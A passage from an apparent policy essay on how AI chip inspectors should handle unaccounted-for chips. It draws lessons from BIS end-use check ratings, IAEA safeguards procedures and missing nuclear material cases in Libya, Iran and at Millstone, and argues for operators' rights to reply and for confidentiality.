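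Avellar and Grunewald suggest a milder response, in which the inspectors' report on discrepancies and explanations could lead to a follow-up inspection or inform a decision on renewing the operator's licence. A missing chip could then count against an honest operator a year later, after the people who could explain the absence have left. Operators should therefore see the report when inspectors file it and be able to attach a reply.

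The MIRI draft treaty is designed for disputes between states. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a party could request a challenge inspection, a neutral examination of a covered facility at short notice. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would approve these inspections. The council acts by unanimous consent, so a member could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft takes as a model, a challenge inspection by contrast goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote against it within 12 hours.

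The MIRI draft would give a party five days to answer an inquiry, which is enough time to send records but often too little to recover a chip from a foreign repair centre. If the council confirmed a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. The draft also allows states to take targeted cyber or military action in extreme cases, if they have credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. Forty missing chips would be very weak evidence of such an attempt, and an early finding that they were merely "unaccounted for" could keep a dispute over records from escalating.

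### Compliant, non-compliant or unverified

After an end-use check, American export officials can already record that the result was inconclusive without accusing the buyer of a violation. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes three ratings. A favourable rating means the buyer is complying fully. An unfavourable rating means the visiting officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion. An unverified rating means the officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer would not cooperate or could not be found, or because the officer could not establish what had happened to the goods. A compliance specialist, not the officer, recommends the rating to a supervisor.

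If BIS had only two ratings, it would have to respond to a locked door by either clearing a possible smuggler or accusing a company that might just have moved. The unverified rating avoids both errors. A chip inspector could use the same rating for a server that staff could not open that day or a shipment held by customs.

The rating protects a company only if its consequences differ from those of an unfavourable rating, and in the American system they are partly the same. BIS classes both as "unsatisfactory" and puts the companies on an internal watch list, so officials screen their future licences more closely. But only an unfavourable rating automatically calls for an investigation.

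BIS also keeps a public Unverified List of foreign companies whose good faith it could not confirm. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to sell to these companies and must obtain a signed statement from them before shipping goods that need no licence. BIS removes a company from the list once it can verify it. Under a policy announced in October 2022, BIS would begin listing a company if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days after the request. After another 60 days of obstruction, it would begin moving the company to the Entity List, whose members need licences that officials often refuse. These deadlines put pressure on governments that block checks, but they also penalize companies that would have welcomed the visit. When a government blocks a check on chips, talks between governments should come before any penalty for the operator.

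The inspector general's audit found that BIS had trouble finishing the cases it opened. Auditors reviewed 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong from the 2020 to 2024 fiscal years and found 99 still open. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, which covered goods worth about $1.75 million. Specialists were supposed to submit favourable results to a supervisor within ten days and unsatisfactory ones within five. Staff had failed to close the other 76 checks on time, and half had been open for more than a year.

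Because of the delays, specialists had not added Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results to the watch list in 13 cases and had not opened a preliminary investigation in five. Managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors, partly because the case-tracking software could not send reminders and supervisors had to look up each check by hand. A chip inspectorate would need software that sends a case to a more senior official when a deadline expires.

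Honest companies should worry about how BIS handled the 23 missing checks. It flagged the buyers for extra scrutiny before they could receive more American goods, although its officers had never visited them. The extra screening may have been sensible, because BIS had chosen these shipments as risky. But a chip registry should record such cases as "not checked", without implying anything about the operator, and inspectors should then make the visit.

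### From discrepancy to the IAEA Board

Nuclear inspectors follow a longer sequence that ends with governments. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, describes it in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. If a discrepancy involves a significant quantity of nuclear material, inspectors classify it as a possible anomaly and report it to the agency's Director General. Refusing access to inspectors is also an anomaly. In every case, the state first gets a chance to explain.

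The IAEA normally sends the state a written statement within 60 days of each inspection, listing any discrepancies and whether inspectors have resolved them, according to its glossary. If the state's explanations are inadequate, the agency can consult it and seek a special inspection, which may cover places and records not open to routine inspectors. The Director General can take an unresolved case to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board can demand urgent action, find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot physically stop a diversion.

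North Korea went through the sequence within months. Inspections in 1992 contradicted its declaration about plutonium, and that autumn the agency gave it several chances to explain. It then refused a special inspection. The Director General reported the refusal in February 1993, and the Board demanded access, then found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April. Iran's case took three years, from the agency's first questions in September 2002 to the Board's finding in September 2005.

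By 2020 the IAEA's Director General had brought eight states to the Board, and the outcomes varied with the states' behaviour. UNIDIR counts four findings of non-compliance, against Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria. Romania itself reported that its former regime had secretly carried out small reprocessing experiments, and asked for a special inspection. The Board informed the Security Council about Romania, and later about Libya, without asking it to act. The Board expressed serious concern about South Korea and Egypt but did not report them to the Council. A chip scheme could likewise treat operators more gently when they report a loss before inspectors discover it, which would also give them a reason to keep looking for missing chips.

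The IAEA does not have to prove that a state built a weapon. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the negotiators of the standard agreement expected proof of diversion to be rare, so they allowed the Board to act when the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Carlson argues that suspicion alone is not enough. The Board should conclude that material was diverted only if the evidence makes this more likely than not, which is the usual standard in international fact-finding, and the agency must first seriously investigate any reasonable explanation. A state that refuses to cooperate can be in breach for that reason alone, without any finding about where the material went.

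A chip panel could use the same distinctions, finding that an operator diverted the chips, obstructed the inspection or kept poor records, or that the chips remain unaccounted for. The last finding can still have serious consequences. In January 2026 the agency told Iran that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that no declared material had been diverted (IAEA, 2026). The agency did not accuse Iran of diversion, but other governments could still treat the statement as grounds for suspicion.

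### Three cases of missing nuclear material

The quickest of the three cases ended in ten days. On 14 March 2023, inspectors visited a Libyan site outside government control and found that ten drums holding about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium concentrate were missing. They had planned to visit the previous year but postponed the inspection because of fighting and insecurity in the region, so the drums could have disappeared long before. The agency told its member states the next day in a confidential statement that soon reached the press, according to Reuters' *Tons of uranium missing from Libyan site, IAEA tells member States*.

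Forces in eastern Libya then announced that they had found the drums near the warehouse. Inspectors returned on 21 March, confirmed the contents and watched staff move the drums back into storage. By 24 March the agency had told its members that only a relatively small amount was still missing, according to Reuters' *IAEA* (2023). The agency concluded that someone had brought the drums back after the earlier inspection. Even after missing material is found, inspectors may still need to ask who took it and why.

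In the Iranian case, the difficulty was in the measurement. In August 2011 inspectors weighed uranium metal and waste from old experiments at a Tehran laboratory and measured 19.8 kilograms less than the 270.7 kilograms the operator had declared. The agency published the gap that November, and a US ambassador publicly suggested it might be connected to weapons research. The agency asked for the records and staff from the experiments, which dated from 1995 to 2002. Iran replied that the records no longer existed and the staff were unavailable, according to the Iran Times. Iran offered to process all the waste and extract the uranium so that inspectors could measure it properly.

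IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2012) records that by August 2012 the agency had lowered its estimate of the gap after further measurements and Iranian corrections, and that both sides had agreed to more analysis. In *The Case of the “Missing” 19.8 kg of Iranian Uranium* (2014), the physicist Yousaf Butt, a critic of the agency, argued that nothing had ever been missing. The waste had been under the agency's seal since 2003, uranium mixed with other waste is very hard to measure, and 19.8 kilograms is only 0.2 percent of a significant quantity of natural uranium. Butt also complained that year that the agency had never publicly explained the outcome.

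Butt's argument about the seal goes too far. An intact seal shows that nobody removed material after 2003, but it can't show what happened to the uranium earlier, and the experiments ended in 2002. The complaint about publicity is stronger, because the suspicion made international news while the later correction appeared in one paragraph of a long report. The case also shows the need for a rule on old records. If operators know how many years they must keep repair and shipping records, inspectors can fairly hold missing records against them within that period but not afterwards.

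Chips are more like fuel rods than waste, because inspectors can count chips and rods. In November 2000 the operator of Millstone, a nuclear power station in Connecticut, told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it could not find two spent fuel rods. According to Travers's staff paper for the commission, *Spent Fuel Missing from Millstone Unit 1*, workers had removed the rods in 1972 when they took apart a damaged fuel assembly. One rod bent and would not go back in, and workers replaced the other with a new part. They put both rods in a canister in the storage pool, and records from 1979 and 1980 showed them there.

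The operator's investigation concluded that workers had probably cut up the rods and sent the pieces to a low-level waste site with other scrap between 1985 and 1992. The pool inventory had therefore been wrong for at least eight years before anyone noticed. Dominion (2002), which bought the station in 2001, dated the cutting to 1979, but that is hard to reconcile with the 1980 record.

The NRC found no evidence of theft, according to Nuclear Engineering International, but in June 2002 it proposed a $288,000 fine for failures to account properly for the rods and to report the loss in time. Dominion did not contest the fine, and the previous owner reimbursed Dominion. In April 2004 the NRC was still evaluating what the consequences would be if the rods were at either of two waste sites, in South Carolina and Washington State, according to an NRC letter (2004).

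This is a useful precedent for cases where a chip is never found. The regulator penalised the plant for poor records, which it could prove, and did not allege theft. It also held the company responsible without knowing where the rods were, so the company could not avoid a penalty by losing the evidence. A chip panel could likewise fine an operator for failing to account for 40 chips while leaving open whether anyone had smuggled them.

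### Protecting the operator

Before each decision, the operator should see what the inspectors found and have time to reply. The IAEA's standard agreement requires the Board to give a state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. Carlson notes that this rule protects states but also helps the Board, because a state that does not use the opportunity strengthens the case against itself.

The right to reply is harder to guarantee when a case began with a tip. MIRI's draft would conceal the identity of anonymous sources. An operator cannot answer evidence it has never seen. Inspectors could therefore use a secret tip to choose which site to visit, but they should base a formal finding only on evidence the operator can challenge.

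Inspectors should also keep the operator's name confidential until there is a finding. A rumour of smuggling could cost a cloud company customers and credit even if the chips turned up a week later. The IAEA must protect commercial secrets and may give its Board only the information it needs, according to UNIDIR. But the Libyan statement leaked almost immediately after the agency sent it to all its members, so fewer people should see the details of an open chip case. Inspectors can still ask makers and customs officers to look out for the missing serial numbers without naming the owner or alleging a crime.

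Secrecy can also hide neglect, as it did when BIS left 99 checks open. An outside auditor should have access to every case file, and the inspectorate should publish yearly totals of its checks, inquiries, alarms and outcomes. It should list unverified and overdue cases separately, because inspectors could otherwise make their record look better by leaving a doubtful case open instead of admitting a false alarm.

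Published totals would also test the inspectors' assumptions. With 790 chips and a tolerance of seven, about five in every 100 visits to honest operators should raise a false alarm. If the planned absence rate were correct, ten or more false alarms would occur only about 2 percent of the time. Such a result would therefore give inspectors good reason to think that honest operators are missing more chips than expected and that the threshold needs to change.

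Staff at an inspectorate that keeps raising false alarms will also learn to ignore alarms. Under the one-chip rule in the earlier example of 1,000 operators, only about 7 percent of alarms were real, so the chance that the first ten would all be false is roughly even. Officials who have just closed ten cases after seeing repair receipts may be slow to investigate the eleventh. With the larger sample, about half of the alarms were real, and the chance of ten false ones in a row is only about 1 in 1,000.

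Governments and the public can lose confidence in the same way. After the Iranian case, Butt advised readers to "be very wary of what you hear from the IAEA". He was an established critic, but the agency had made his argument easier to make by publicising the gap more clearly than its resolution. If a suspicion has become public, inspectors should publish the innocent explanation just as openly, with the operator's consent where it involves commercial details.
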